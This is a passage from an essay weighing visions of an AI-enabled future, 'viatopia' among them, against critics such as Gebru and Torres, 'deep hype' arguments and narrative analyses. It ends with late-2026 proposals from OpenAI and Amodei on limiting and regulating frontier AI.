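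Dai is less hopeful that time alone would help. He thinks people are bad at philosophy and don't realize it, care too much about status, and are easy to manipulate, so a longer discussion could just prolong their mistakes. Ord originally put security first, but Dai expects humanity to be secure only once it has largely corrected these flaws. If Dai is right, the discussion would have to begin before humanity is safe.

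Even a well-run viatopia would favour some values over others. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made a similar objection to Rawls in 1973, arguing that wealth and personal freedom are more useful to people with individual plans than to people whose ideal is a close community. Someone focused on preventing suffering might want humanity to give up the option of settling the galaxy, because keeping it open keeps astronomical suffering possible. Believers who think God has already revealed the good life may see no point in a long search for it. MacAskill could fairly answer that every arrangement favours someone and that his is less partial than a fixed ideal would be, but then its supporters should say openly who would lose.

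Stocker also quotes the nineteenth-century Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who objected to making living people hold up a floor for others to dance on some day. His complaint is strong against a poor and frightened world that waits 500 generations for paradise, but much weaker against viatopia. MacAskill's first condition for viatopia is abundance, so the people who wait could live about as well as those in common-sense utopia, and they might then see little reason ever to stop waiting.

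### Visions as tools of power

Some critics think talk of utopia serves the people building AI. In "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the race to build artificial general intelligence comes from seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these to the eugenics movement, which also promised to improve humanity and assumed that some kinds of people were better than others. In their view, the promise of utopia helps companies gather power and excuse present harms, such as biased systems and badly paid workers. They want engineers to build systems that have well-defined tasks and that others can test.

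In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses "deep hype" for promises so grand and distant that hardly anyone can check them. He quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who expects that AI will cure terrible diseases and that people will then travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy. He argues that such promises attract money for years and make private companies look like the natural guardians of humanity's future, while elected governments look slow and obsolete. He also notes that Sam Altman warns about the dangers of AI while his company Worldcoin sells an identity system for the AI age.

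This describes the promises about galaxies well, but it fits the nearer-term ones less well, because Altman and Amodei have both given dates and outsiders can now check some of what AI does. In November 2026, for example, the independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. Belsunces Gonçalves also places Yudkowsky in the same broad longtermist camp as AI enthusiasts, although Yudkowsky wants to shut down AI development. Hopes for a vast future can evidently lead people to oppose AI companies as well as fund them.

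Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, examine the critics' vision too. They compare one text from each of three groups: researchers who fear extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to accelerate AI, and Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They conclude that each group's story narrows the policies that people consider. The first leads towards central control and the second towards no regulation, while some critics of AI come to think that reform is futile. DAIR's text shows that the critics also have hopes for society, since it describes a better world in which communities help design technology and can refuse it. With only one text from each group, the comparison can't show how much these stories have influenced any government.

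The main reply to the political critique is that misusing an idea doesn't make it false. If a company profits from telling people that a galaxy of happy minds would be good, that is a reason to check its arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that the minds would be unhappy or that their happiness would be worthless. The same applies to a defender's affiliations. Torres, in *A Harmful Idea*, points out that Avital Balwit, who had defended longtermism, worked at an institute run by Bostrom. That is useful to know, but it can't settle which of them is right, and Torres also answers Balwit's text in detail.

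Misuse matters much more to whether someone should promote a vision. Someone who thinks a blissful galaxy would be wonderful might still keep quiet about it if companies would predictably use the vision to escape regulation. Eugenics gives good reason for this caution, because well-meaning supporters of "better" humans helped create laws under which doctors forcibly sterilized people. The critique is therefore a weak argument about what would be good, but a fairly strong one about who should have the power to pursue it.

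The proposals of late 2026 show why that second argument matters. OpenAI says "society must answer" how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. But its proposal relies on agreements between companies, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that it gives governments no specific role and names nobody to verify the limits. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants binding laws, under which public agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and regulators could block dangerous ones. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that President Trump has opposed broad restrictions, though the Democrats' midterm victories may bring tougher rules. American voters may therefore get some say in the pace of AI, but most of the people who would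 live with the results can't vote in the US.
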